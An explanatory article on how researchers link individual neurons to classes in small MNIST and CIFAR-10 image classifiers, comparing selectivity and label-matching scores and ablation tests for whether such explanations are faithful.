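# Neuron-level explanations of small image classifiers: linking groups of neurons to classes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and judging whether the account is faithful

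## Small image classifiers and three meanings of "faithful"

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, long chains of multiplications and additions whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled examples. Since no programmer chose the weights, nobody knows at first why a trained network gives the answers it does. A network consists of neurons, each of which outputs a single number for an image, and one popular way to explain its answers is to link some of these neurons to a label. For example, researchers might link five neurons to the digit 3, or two neurons to trucks. Whether such an explanation is true of the network depends on how one interprets it, and people often use the same words to mean different things.

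### The pictures and the networks

Much of the evidence comes from two collections of small images. One of them, MNIST, contains handwritten digits from 0 to 9. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28×28 grid of 784 grey levels from 0 to 255 (ink). Half of the digits were written by employees of the US Census Bureau and half by high-school students, whose writing is harder to recognise. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so anyone who studies a neuron using only images from the start of the test file sees how it responds to the easier digits.

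CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32×32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers per image. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Each has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Classifying these photographs is much harder than classifying MNIST digits, because a 3 is a stroke or two on an empty background, while a frog can appear anywhere in the frame and against any background.

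Researchers use two main types of network on these pictures. In a fully connected network every neuron takes in every number from the layer before, so a neuron in the first layer has one weight per pixel. In a convolutional network a unit has only a small grid of weights, its filter, and the program slides this filter across the picture and computes the same weighted sum at each position. The result is a map of numbers instead of a single number, and the unit that produces the map is a channel. To treat a channel as one neuron, analysts often take the average or the maximum of its map, as Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, note. (The choice matters. A channel that responds strongly to something in one corner has a high maximum and a low average.)

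Fully connected and convolutional networks both do well on MNIST. LeCun and colleagues list an error rate of 4.7% for a network with one hidden layer of 300 neurons and 0.95% for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, convolutional networks do much better. The fully connected networks in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, classified about 98% of the MNIST test images correctly but only 42% of the CIFAR-10 ones, whereas Krizhevsky reports 82% for a plain convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the fully connected networks, which were given shrunken greyscale copies of the images and had nine tenths of their weights pruned, but the gap is large. So it makes sense that *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses single neurons as its units on MNIST and convolutional filters on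 CIFAR-10.

### One image, start to finish

A hypothetical fully connected network has 784 inputs, one hidden layer of four neurons (A, B, C and D) and ten outputs. It has 3,176 weights and 14 biases.

The input is a handwritten 3. Each hidden neuron multiplies every pixel value by its own weight for that pixel, adds up the 784 products, and then adds its bias, a constant that makes the neuron easier or harder to switch on. Neuron A gets a weighted sum of 2.4 and has a bias of −0.4, which makes 2.0. Neuron D gets −1.7 and has a bias of 0.2, which makes −1.5. The last step is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), a rule that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

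activation = max(0, weighted sum + bias)

So on this image A has an activation of 2.0, D has 0, and we assume B and C both have 1.0. Each of the ten outputs then does the same kind of sum over the four activations, without the ReLU, to give the class score for one digit. The table gives the outgoing weights for four of the digits. The output biases are zero, and the other six digits score too low to matter.

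| Hidden neuron | Activation on this 3 | Weight into "2" | Weight into "3" | Weight into "5" | Weight into "8" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| D | 0.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

The score for "3" is 2.0×0.5 + 1.0×2.0 + 1.0×1.0 = 4.0. The same calculation gives 1.0 for "2", 1.5 for "5" and 2.5 for "8". The classifier predicts "3" because it has the highest score. The softmax function can convert the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all ten.

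The networks used in actual studies are not much bigger than a four-neuron digit reader. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports 96.7% accuracy on MNIST for a network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons, few enough for a person to examine each one. Retraining such networks also takes little compute, so researchers can test whether a finding holds for networks of a given kind or only for the one they trained. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) generated 1,000 networks with two hidden layers of 50 neurons under each of three regimes: no training, ordinary training, and training with dropout, which silences a random fifth of the hidden neurons at each step.

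Small size also makes exhaustive tests possible. Lässig hid which output neuron belonged to which digit and tried to recover the assignment from the angles between the neurons' weight vectors, comparing all 3,628,800 possible orderings with a reference averaged over five networks. The method identified every output neuron correctly in the dropout networks but only 38% of them in the ordinary ones, although the two kinds of network classify digits about equally well. Accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how a network is organized internally, and it is even weaker on MNIST, where even very simple models score high. In *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models* (2025), a single 784×10 table of weights with no hidden layer gets 92.5%.

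### What "these are the 3 neurons" can mean

Suppose someone records the activations of A on the whole test set and finds an average of 2.0 on 3s and exactly zero on every other digit. Calling A the 3 neuron is then correct as a description of when A is active. This descriptive claim covers only how the activation depends on the image. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat it as the target of most existing neuron explanations, so a good explanation tells a reader which inputs produce a high activation and which do not. Researchers have many scores for how well a neuron matches a class in this sense. Yan and colleagues call this match "faithfulness".

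The causal claim is that the prediction "3" depends on the neuron. This is false for A, even though A is an ideal "3 neuron" by the descriptive standard. Setting A to zero and running the image again lowers the four scores from 1.0, 4.0, 1.5 and 2.5 to 0.0, 3.0, 0.5 and 1.5, so "3" still wins by the same margin. A has the same weight, 0.5, into all ten class scores, so it raises and lowers them together. The softmax probabilities don't change either, because adding a constant to every score multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels.

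Fixing B at zero instead changes the scores to 0.0, 2.0, 2.5 and 2.0, and the prediction becomes "5". But B is not a "3 neuron" in the descriptive sense, because in this network it is just as active on 2s. A typical 2 activates B and D at 1.0 each, and "2" wins with a score of 3.0. A search for neurons that respond only to 3s would have selected A but not B.

Neuron A is artificial in that its ten outgoing weights agree exactly. But neurons that hardly matter are common enough that *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) lists "frivolous neurons" among the standard hazards of interpretation. An engineer can delete some of these outright; others are redundant and can be removed by reworking the weight matrices. To resolve the ambiguity, one can intervene on the neuron. Räuker and colleagues reason that if a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, then ablating it (putting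 it out of action) should worsen performance on dogs.

*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) makes such interventions on a LeNet digit classifier. It assigns each neuron a strength with which it counts for or against each digit, then tests the assignment by changing the activations of 20 neurons in the hidden linear layer. Changing the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against a digit succeeded every time for every digit except 1. Changing the 20 that counted most strongly for a digit was meant to flip the prediction to that digit, and did so about 60% of the time, except for 3, 4 and 9. The two groups therefore differed considerably in causal influence, although the ranking looks equally sensible in both directions.

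It is easy to mistake either claim for the other. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (2026) examines the outgoing weights of a small MNIST network digit by digit. Two hidden neurons have positive weights into the score for 0, and the paper takes this to suggest that their features occur more often in images of 0. The weights cannot show this, because a weight determines only how much a neuron adds to a score when it is active. A neuron with a large positive weight into the score for 0 could be inactive on every 0 in the test set. Finding out how often it is active on 0s requires recording its activations.

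A mechanistic claim describes what the neurons compute and how that computation leads to the answer, not only that the answer depends on them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, split such an explanation into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", the part of the network that carries it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a checkable definition in which an explanation is faithful to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the network's own activations on the same data. They call this explanatory faithfulness and distinguish it from behavioural faithfulness, which only requires the explanation and the model to produce the same outputs.

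Neuron B shows why the ablation result falls short of this. Without B, the network mistakes the 3 for a 5. That fits with B responding to ink at the upper right, where a 3 has a stroke and a 5 has little. It fits equally well with B responding to blank paper at the upper left, where a 5 has its upright. On an empty image, B should be inactive if the first account is right and strongly active if the second is, but switching B off on ordinary 3s cannot decide between them. In a network this small, one could look up B's 784 incoming weights, but a list of weights doesn't explain what they do. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point about networks in general: researchers have complete access to every number inside them and still lack understanding.

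Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, describe the same two gaps for large language models, using Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. Their example is refusal, when a model declines to answer a harmful request. Being able to predict refusals from a layer's activations does not show that the layer computes refusal. Even if editing the layer changes how often the model refuses, researchers have not necessarily found *the* refusal mechanism, and the effect may not carry over to new prompts.

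The second gap also appears in specialists' work. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, audited ten papers and judged that five used a good validation score to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions under which the score would single out the proposed cause. Three more did so in part. None of the ten had a section on those assumptions. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and one person coded them, so the audit cannot show how common the practice is. Their follow-up on thirty papers also found no such section, but the coders worked from titles and abstracts, which are unlikely to mention one.

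### Convincing and faithful

The nine test images on which neuron A is most active are all 3s. A picture of them is accurate, but a reader will come away believing that the network uses A to recognise 3s, because a person would have designed it that way.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The square of 3s is plausible in this sense. The paper is about language systems, but its rules for testing faithfulness also apply to image classifiers. One rule is to keep human judgement of quality out of the test, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

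Another rule is to leave the correct labels out when scoring an explanation, because an account of the network has to cover its mistakes too. Suppose a network reads a sloppy 5 as a 3. Scoring the "3 neurons" against the true labels would count their activity on that image against the explanation, even though that activity may be precisely what produced the wrong answer.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

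They also doubt that "faithful" should be a yes-or-no verdict. Any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They ask instead for the degree of faithfulness to be reported for a particular model, task and set of inputs. For neuron B, that would mean reporting the fraction of 3s whose prediction changes when the neuron is removed, and which 3s keep the same prediction.

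Measuring degrees of faithfulness requires a criterion, and the criteria in use conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) studies explanations that pick out the important parts of an input, and proves that any two of three established criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One criterion tests whether the prediction survives when only the chosen parts are kept, and another tests whether it suffers when they are deleted. These two can disagree when the input contains the same evidence twice, because either copy alone preserves the prediction, so deleting just one does no damage. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that one of the criteria must be wrong, because in their view the word "faithful" leaves certain choices open, such as what the explanation claims and which comparisons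 bear on it. They hold that whoever applies the word has to make those choices and defend them.

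## Scoring one neuron against a class

The descriptive claim that a neuron is active on one class and not on the others is the easiest kind to check with numbers. An analyst records the neuron's activation on every test image and compares the activations with the image labels. Many formulas can make this comparison, but some give a perfect score to a poor description of the neuron.

### The class selectivity index

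One common formula, the class selectivity index, has its origins in neuroscience. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted it to artificial networks, among them a fully connected network trained on MNIST and an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. They average the neuron's activation over the test images of each class and take the highest of these averages, μ_max. (For a convolutional channel they use the average of its map.) Then they take the average over all the other classes, μ_rest:

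selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Suppose a neuron's average activation is 2.0 on 3s and 0.5 on the other nine digits. Its index is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6. A neuron with the same average on every class gets 0, and a neuron that is active on only one class gets 1, as neuron A in the four-neuron digit reader would. (The range from 0 to 1 depends on the ReLU, which rules out negative activations.)

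Because of the division, the score depends only on the ratio between the two averages. Averages of 0.02 and 0.005 also give 0.6, which makes it easier to compare layers whose activations differ in size. But a neuron that is active on only 1% of 3s, and on no other digit, also gets a perfect score of 1, even though it would be odd to call it "the 3 neuron".

A low index can also mislead, because, as Morcos and colleagues point out, a neuron with a little information about every class gets one. In an extreme case, a neuron's activation could be almost exactly 1.0 on every 0, 1.1 on every 1, and so on up to 1.9 on every 9. The highest class average is 1.9 and the average over the other classes is 1.4, so the index is 0.5 / 3.3, or about 0.15, even though the activation is enough to identify the digit.

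Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the class. Their conclusions stayed broadly the same, but the two measures do not always change in the same direction. In the CIFAR-10 networks, batch normalization (a step that rescales activations during training) lowered the channels' selectivity but raised their mutual information. An analyst using only the selectivity index might have wrongly concluded that these channels carried less information about the class.

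The index also allows only one top class. A neuron with an activation of 1 on every cat and dog in CIFAR-10, and 0 on everything else, has a μ_max of 1 and a μ_rest of 1/9. Its index is 0.8, which looks like a fairly pure cat neuron (or dog neuron, since the two classes tie). Detecting that it responds to both classes requires scoring it against particular labels, including labels broader than a single class.

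### Two lists and a formula

Oikarinen and colleagues put this kind of scoring into a general form, called NeuronEval, which uses two lists of equal length. The activation vector, *a*, holds the neuron's activation on each image of the probe dataset. The label vector, *c*, holds a 1 for each image the label applies to and a 0 for every other image. If people do the labelling, an entry can also be the fraction of raters who thought the label applied. A score is any function *s*(*a*, *c*) that turns the two lists into one number. With the CIFAR-10 test set as the probe dataset, each list has 10,000 entries, and the label vector for "cat" contains 1,000 ones.

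Evaluations from 19 studies fit this form, even though some researchers asked people to judge photographs and others used a language model to predict the activations. The common form makes it easier to see whether two studies differ in the formula, the source of the labels, the choice of images, or whether an entry stands for a whole image or a single pixel. Oikarinen and colleagues add that the images used for scoring should not be the ones that suggested the label.

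Many of the formulas need yes-or-no activations. The usual method is to count a fixed top fraction of the images, say the 5% with the highest activations, as active, so the result depends partly on that cut-off. Three scores then follow from simple counts:

share of active images in the class = (active and in the class) / (active)

share of the class that activates = (active and in the class) / (in the class)

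overlap score = (active and in the class) / (active, in the class, or both)

The overlap score is also called intersection over union (IoU). The two shares are usually called precision and recall, but papers differ on which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity, so they call the share of active images that belong to the class recall. Researchers who treat the neuron as a detector of the class call the same share precision.

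Correlation needs no cut-off on the activations. For each image, one multiplies the activation's deviation from its mean by the label's deviation from its mean. The correlation is the average of these products divided by the product of the standard deviations of the activations and the labels. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when there is no linear relation.

AUPRC stands for area under the precision-recall curve. One ranks the images by how strongly the label applies, works down the ranking, and tracks both shares along the way. With yes-or-no labels there are only two steps, the images with the label and then all the images, and the area reduces to a short formula:

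AUPRC = R × P + (1 − R) × f

Here f is the fraction of all images that activate the neuron, R is the fraction of those activating images that belong to the class, and P is the fraction of the class's images that activate the neuron.

### A neuron for cats and dogs

The neuron that is active on all cats and dogs and nothing else is active on 2,000 of the 10,000 test images. The table gives its scores for three labels. "Animal" covers six of the ten classes: bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse.

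| Label | Images with the label | Share of active images with the label | Share of labelled images that activate | Overlap | Correlation | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| cat or dog | 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| animal | 6,000 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

The correct label is "cat or dog", but "animal" fits just as large a share of the active images, because every cat and dog is an animal. This share excludes the 4,000 birds, deer, frogs and horses that leave the neuron inactive. A very common way to check an explanation is to show people the images with the highest activations and ask whether the label fits. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, that procedure measures only this share. It is popular because nobody has to look at the inactive images. But every image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 already has a class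 label, so for labels made up of whole classes, including the inactive images requires no extra labelling.

"Cat" ties with the correct label on the share of labelled images that activate the neuron, because every cat activates it and dogs aren't counted when scoring "cat". The correct label scores clearly higher than the other two on overlap, correlation and AUPRC.

Morcos and colleagues use the selectivity index on a dataset's own classes, but one can apply the formula to any label by taking the average activation on images with and without that label. "Cat" then gets 0.8 and "cat or dog" gets 1. "Animal" also gets 1, because the neuron's average activation is 0.33 on animals and exactly zero on everything else. So the index, like a check of the top images, does not penalize a label for being too broad.

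### Missing labels and extra labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned these two errors into tests of the scores themselves. If a label describes a neuron well, a damaged copy of the label should describe it less well, so any reasonable score should go down.

The missing-labels test first computes a neuron's score with its correct label. It then removes the label, with probability one half, from each image that has it. For the neuron above, about 1,000 of the 2,000 cats and dogs keep their label. The test recomputes the score and averages the change over repeated random removals. The damaged label simulates one that is too specific, like "cat".

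The extra-labels test, by contrast, mimics a label that is too broad. It keeps the correct labels and adds the label to randomly chosen other images until about twice as many images have it. In the example, each of the 8,000 other images gets the label with probability 2,000 / 8,000, or one quarter.

With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a neuron counts toward passing if its score drops by more than 0.001 on average, no matter how much more. A score passes if more than 90% of neurons meet this threshold in both tests, on both real neurons and simulated ones whose activations match a label perfectly. The real neurons came from eight settings with vision and language models, none of which used MNIST or CIFAR-10.

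Five of the 18 scores passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and overlap. Eleven failed at least one test, and two had inconclusive results. Cosine similarity is correlation without first subtracting the averages. F1 combines the two shares and always ranks labels in the same order as overlap. The table gives the percentage of real neurons for which the score dropped, for the five scores that passed and five of those that failed.

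| Score | Dropped when labels were missing | Dropped when there were extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Overlap | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Share of the class that activates | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Share of active images in the class | 98.7% | 0.0% |
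| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

The cat-and-dog neuron shows why the two shares fail. AUC, accuracy and the difference in average activation work poorly when a label is rare.

AUC is a popular measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. Here, it is the probability that, for a random image that activates the neuron and a random image that doesn't, the label applies only to the first, with ties counting as half. If a neuron is active on 10 of 10,000 images and the label applies to exactly those 10, both AUC and the overlap score are 1. If the label also applies to 10 inactive images, half of the labelled images are errors and the overlap score falls to 0.5. AUC falls only to 0.9995, because the 10 errors are among 9,990 inactive images and a random pair rarely includes one.

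Accuracy, the fraction of images on which label and activity agree, falls only to 0.999 in the same example, because the neuron is inactive and the label absent on nearly every image. The difference in average activation, which is the numerator of the selectivity index, can also miss missing labels. If 5 of the 10 active images lose their label, they join 9,990 inactive ones, and the average activation of that group stays close to zero, so the difference barely changes. Dividing by the sum of the two averages, as the selectivity index does, doesn't help much, and the index falls by only 0.001.

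In the simulations, AUC, accuracy and the difference in average activation passed both tests every time for labels that cover one image in ten, which is about the share of each class in MNIST and CIFAR-10. AUC still passed at one image in a hundred but failed at one in a thousand. So AUC is an acceptable score for "cat" on CIFAR-10 or "3" on MNIST, but it can become unreliable for finer labels that cover fewer images, such as a white cat seen from behind or a 7 with a bar through the stem.

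A random half of all cats is an unlikely label, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on an ImageNet classifier, replacing the random categories with real narrower and broader ones from a hierarchy of word meanings. The five passing scores passed again. AUC did better with real broader categories than with random ones, but it still dropped for only 52% of neurons.

A good formula can also fail because of the choice of images. Some researchers save effort by scoring a neuron on a mixture of top and random images. With 25 images from the top 0.2% and 25 chosen at random, correlation no longer passed the extra-labels test, because the score dropped for only 60% of neurons. Half of the sampled images activate the neuron strongly, so the result comes close to the share of active images in the class.

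Scores that fail the tests are still in use. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, check a proposed label by having an image generator draw pictures of it and recording how often the neuron responds strongly to them. For one neuron, the proposed label "curly dense coat" got a rate of 0.98 and "small round beards" got 0.26. This is a sensible way to reject a wrong label, but the rate is a version of the share of the class that activates, so the cat-and-dog neuron would do very well on "cat", and presumably on "Siamese kitten" too. On one ImageNet network the new method reached an average rate of 86%, against 58% for the best rival. Its labels also tend to be more specific than those of other methods, which gives them an advantage on this score, so part of the gain may not come from better descriptions. When images are generated, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest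 using them to estimate the share of the class that activates, having people judge what share of the highly activating images belong to the class, and combining the two into F1.

### Passing is not enough

Oikarinen and colleagues present the two tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a good score. To compare the scores further, they used neurons whose correct label they already knew, such as the output neurons of a classifier. They scored every neuron against every label and measured how consistently correct pairs outscored incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gets about 0. Correlation did best, with an average of 0.88. Cosine similarity got 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and overlap 0.81. The share of the class's images that activate the neuron got 0.80, despite having failed a test, while the share of activating images that belong to the class got only 0.67. Scores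 that use the full range of activations did somewhat better than those that need a cut-off, probably because a cut-off discards information. However, output neurons may differ from hidden neurons, which are the ones people mostly want to explain.

Adding a constant to every activation can change a neuron's cosine similarity, a flaw that neither test catches. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of a set of neurons in a bird classifier, cosine similarity's result on the known-label comparison fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while the results for all the other scores stayed the same. The constant makes no meaningful difference to the network, because the next layer's biases could cancel its effect. The selectivity index has the same flaw. Averages of 1 and 0 give an index of 1, but adding 1 to both lowers it to 0.33.

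Overlap has a different weakness, which shows up on neurons that no label fits. Imagine a neuron that is active on a random half of the CIFAR-10 test images. Its overlap with "cat" is 500 / 5,500, or 0.09, and its overlap with "animal" is 3,000 / 8,000, or 0.38. An analyst who searched for the label with the highest overlap would choose "animal" for a neuron that has nothing to do with animals. Its correlation with both labels is zero, so it is worth reporting correlation alongside overlap, especially for neurons that are active on much of the dataset.

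### Do neurons have one main job?

Scoring a neuron against one label at a time makes most sense if the neuron has one main job. Some recent evidence suggests that many neurons do, though most of it comes from language models. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, taking positive and negative activations separately, but warns that the figure depends on the chosen thresholds. Cammarata also found 99–100% of the last-layer neurons easy to interpret in an improved version of InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, found that neurons in language models contribute two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, though a neuron could still do unrelated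 jobs on different occasions.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes a verb agree with its subject. This shows how few neurons a task needs, but does not directly show how many jobs each neuron has. By contrast, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an early ImageNet image classifier, explanations based on single neurons were less complete and harder to understand than those based on principal components, which are weighted combinations of many neurons.

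## Whether class-selective neurons matter to the prediction

A neuron can match a class perfectly without affecting the predictions, as neuron A in the four-neuron digit reader showed. Ablation is the usual way to test whether a network relies on a neuron. Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from such experiments, partly because they removed neurons in different ways and measured different kinds of damage.

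### Ablation, step by step

An analyst runs an image through the network and records the class scores. The analyst then runs the same image again, but replaces the chosen neuron's activation with another value and computes the remaining layers from there. Any difference in the scores is due to the replacement. Repeating this for every test image shows how much the replacement lowers accuracy or raises the loss, a measure of error that also depends on how confident the network was.

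Common replacements for a neuron's activation are zero, its average over many images, and its value on a different image (resample ablation). The choice of replacement can determine the result. Neuron B in the digit reader has an activation of 1.0 on the example 3. Suppose it has the same activation on every 2 and every 3 and is inactive on the other eight digits. Its average over the test set is then about 0.2.

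| Replacement for B | Value | Score for "2" | Score for "3" | Score for "5" | Score for "8" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Zero | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3 |
| Value from a 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Value from a 7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 5 |

As before, setting B to zero makes it look essential. When B is set to its average instead, "3" still has the highest score, though its lead shrinks from 1.5 to 0.1. When B is set to its value from another image, the result depends on which image is used, so the test would have to be repeated with many images.

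*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, points out that setting a neuron's activation to zero is an arbitrary choice and need not be a neutral one. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.0 on every image, and a neuron in the next layer has a weight of 1 on it and a bias of −4. The activation and the bias cancel out, and the first neuron carries no information about the image. Setting its activation to zero still lowers the sum in the next layer by 4, which could switch that neuron off and ruin the predictions, because the later layers were trained with a value of 4.0 and never with zero. Replacing the activation with its average would change nothing. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains, average and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the chosen images and keep whatever is constant.

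But the average can also be a value the neuron never takes. A neuron with an activation of 5.0 on a tenth of the images and zero on the rest has an average of 0.5. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tries using the neuron's most common activation instead. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) searches for the constant that does the least damage, so that less of the remaining damage is due to a badly chosen value.

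Whether zero or the average activation is the more damaging replacement depends on the network. Morcos and colleagues found zero significantly less damaging in their CIFAR-10 networks, so they used it throughout. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zero too aggressive in a language model. One possible reason is that the ReLU makes zero a common activation in image classifiers.

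### Necessary and sufficient groups

A group of neurons is necessary for a behaviour if ablating the group destroys the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives ablating everything outside the group. A group can have either property without the other.

Suppose a class wins if a1 + a2 − 0.5 is above zero, where a1 and a2 are the activations of two neurons. If both activations are 1, the total is 1.5 and the class wins. Removing either neuron lowers the total to 0.5, and the class still wins. Removing both lowers it to −0.5, and the class loses. Each neuron is sufficient, and only the pair is necessary. Because of this redundancy, an analyst who removed one neuron at a time would wrongly conclude that the class depends on neither.

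If the constant is −1.5 instead of −0.5, the total starts at 0.5 and removing either neuron gives −0.5. Both neurons are now necessary, and neither is sufficient alone. The activations are the same in both cases, so no score that compares activations with labels could distinguish the two cases.

### The 2018 finding

Morcos and colleagues began by asking why some networks do well on new images while others only memorize their training images. They found that networks trained on wrong labels, which have to memorize, lost accuracy faster as neurons were removed. Among 200 CIFAR-10 networks trained on the correct labels, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that did well on new images seemed to rely relatively little on individual neurons, which led to the question of whether class-selective neurons were an exception.

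To find out, they set one neuron or channel at a time to zero and measured the effect on the test loss. They then compared the effects with the selectivity indices using Spearman's correlation, which measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If networks relied most on their selective neurons, the correlation should have been strongly positive.

The correlation between a neuron's class selectivity and the effect of removing it was 0.095 for the fully connected MNIST network, where removing many highly selective neurons had almost no effect. For the CIFAR-10 convolutional network it was −0.428, so more selective channels tended to matter less. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective channels did no more damage than removing unselective ones. Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor guide to importance,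 that it might even harm a network, and that studying highly selective neurons could mislead researchers about how networks work.

### Damage to one class

Removing a neuron that helps with only one class can lower overall accuracy by only a limited amount. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the loss of accuracy class by class. One channel in their AlexNet, a convolutional network trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. For more than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer, removing that channel alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

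The largest of 365 drops would probably be above zero by luck alone, so this result needs a control. Zhou and colleagues also removed random directions, which are weighted mixtures of all the channels in a layer, and found that this damaged individual classes less than removing real channels did. The more selective a channel was, the larger its worst class drop tended to be. But selectivity was only a rough guide to which class would suffer. A simple classifier given each channel's selectivity for every class picked the worst-hit class correctly for 38% of channels, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes.

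Overall accuracy reflects a drop in a single class more clearly when there are only ten classes. A 23-point drop in one class lowers it by 2.3 points, compared with 0.06 points when there are 365 classes. But overall accuracy can still mislead, as Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) found on MNIST in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*. Their network had hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons and classified 94.6% of the test images correctly. The table shows the effect of removing certain neurons from the first hidden layer.

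| Neuron removed | Drop in overall accuracy (points) | Effect on particular digits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9 each lost more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | 5 gained 5.7 points |
| 19 | 11.6 | Most of the damage was to 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | Little effect |

Neuron 19 is the best candidate for a "1 neuron", but neuron 12 matters much more to the network as a whole. Meyes and colleagues judged what a neuron represents by the damage its removal caused, not by its activations. Their results show that some neurons matter mainly to one class, but they don't show that selectivity would have identified those neurons.

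A more recent experiment did choose the neurons first. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) picked out 26 neurons in an audio model that were specific to classical music and jazz. Switching them off made the model worse at classifying musical genres, while switching off random neurons had no effect.

### Removing many neurons at once

Redundancy is a more serious problem for the 2018 experiment, because neither overall accuracy nor class accuracy may reveal a neuron's role if other neurons can compensate for its removal. Meyes and colleagues tested for redundancy by removing pairs of neurons from their MNIST network. For some pairs, the damage was greater than the sum of the damage from removing each neuron alone. With one pair removed, the network misclassified over half of the 6s that it had classified correctly with either neuron removed alone.

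In *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018) ranked neurons by a score, set more and more of them to zero from one end of the ranking, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing them in random order. One score was mutual information. Another, related to the selectivity index, measures how much a neuron's on-off behaviour on its most distinctive class differs from its behaviour overall. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes), and averaged the results over 35 or 50 networks of each kind.

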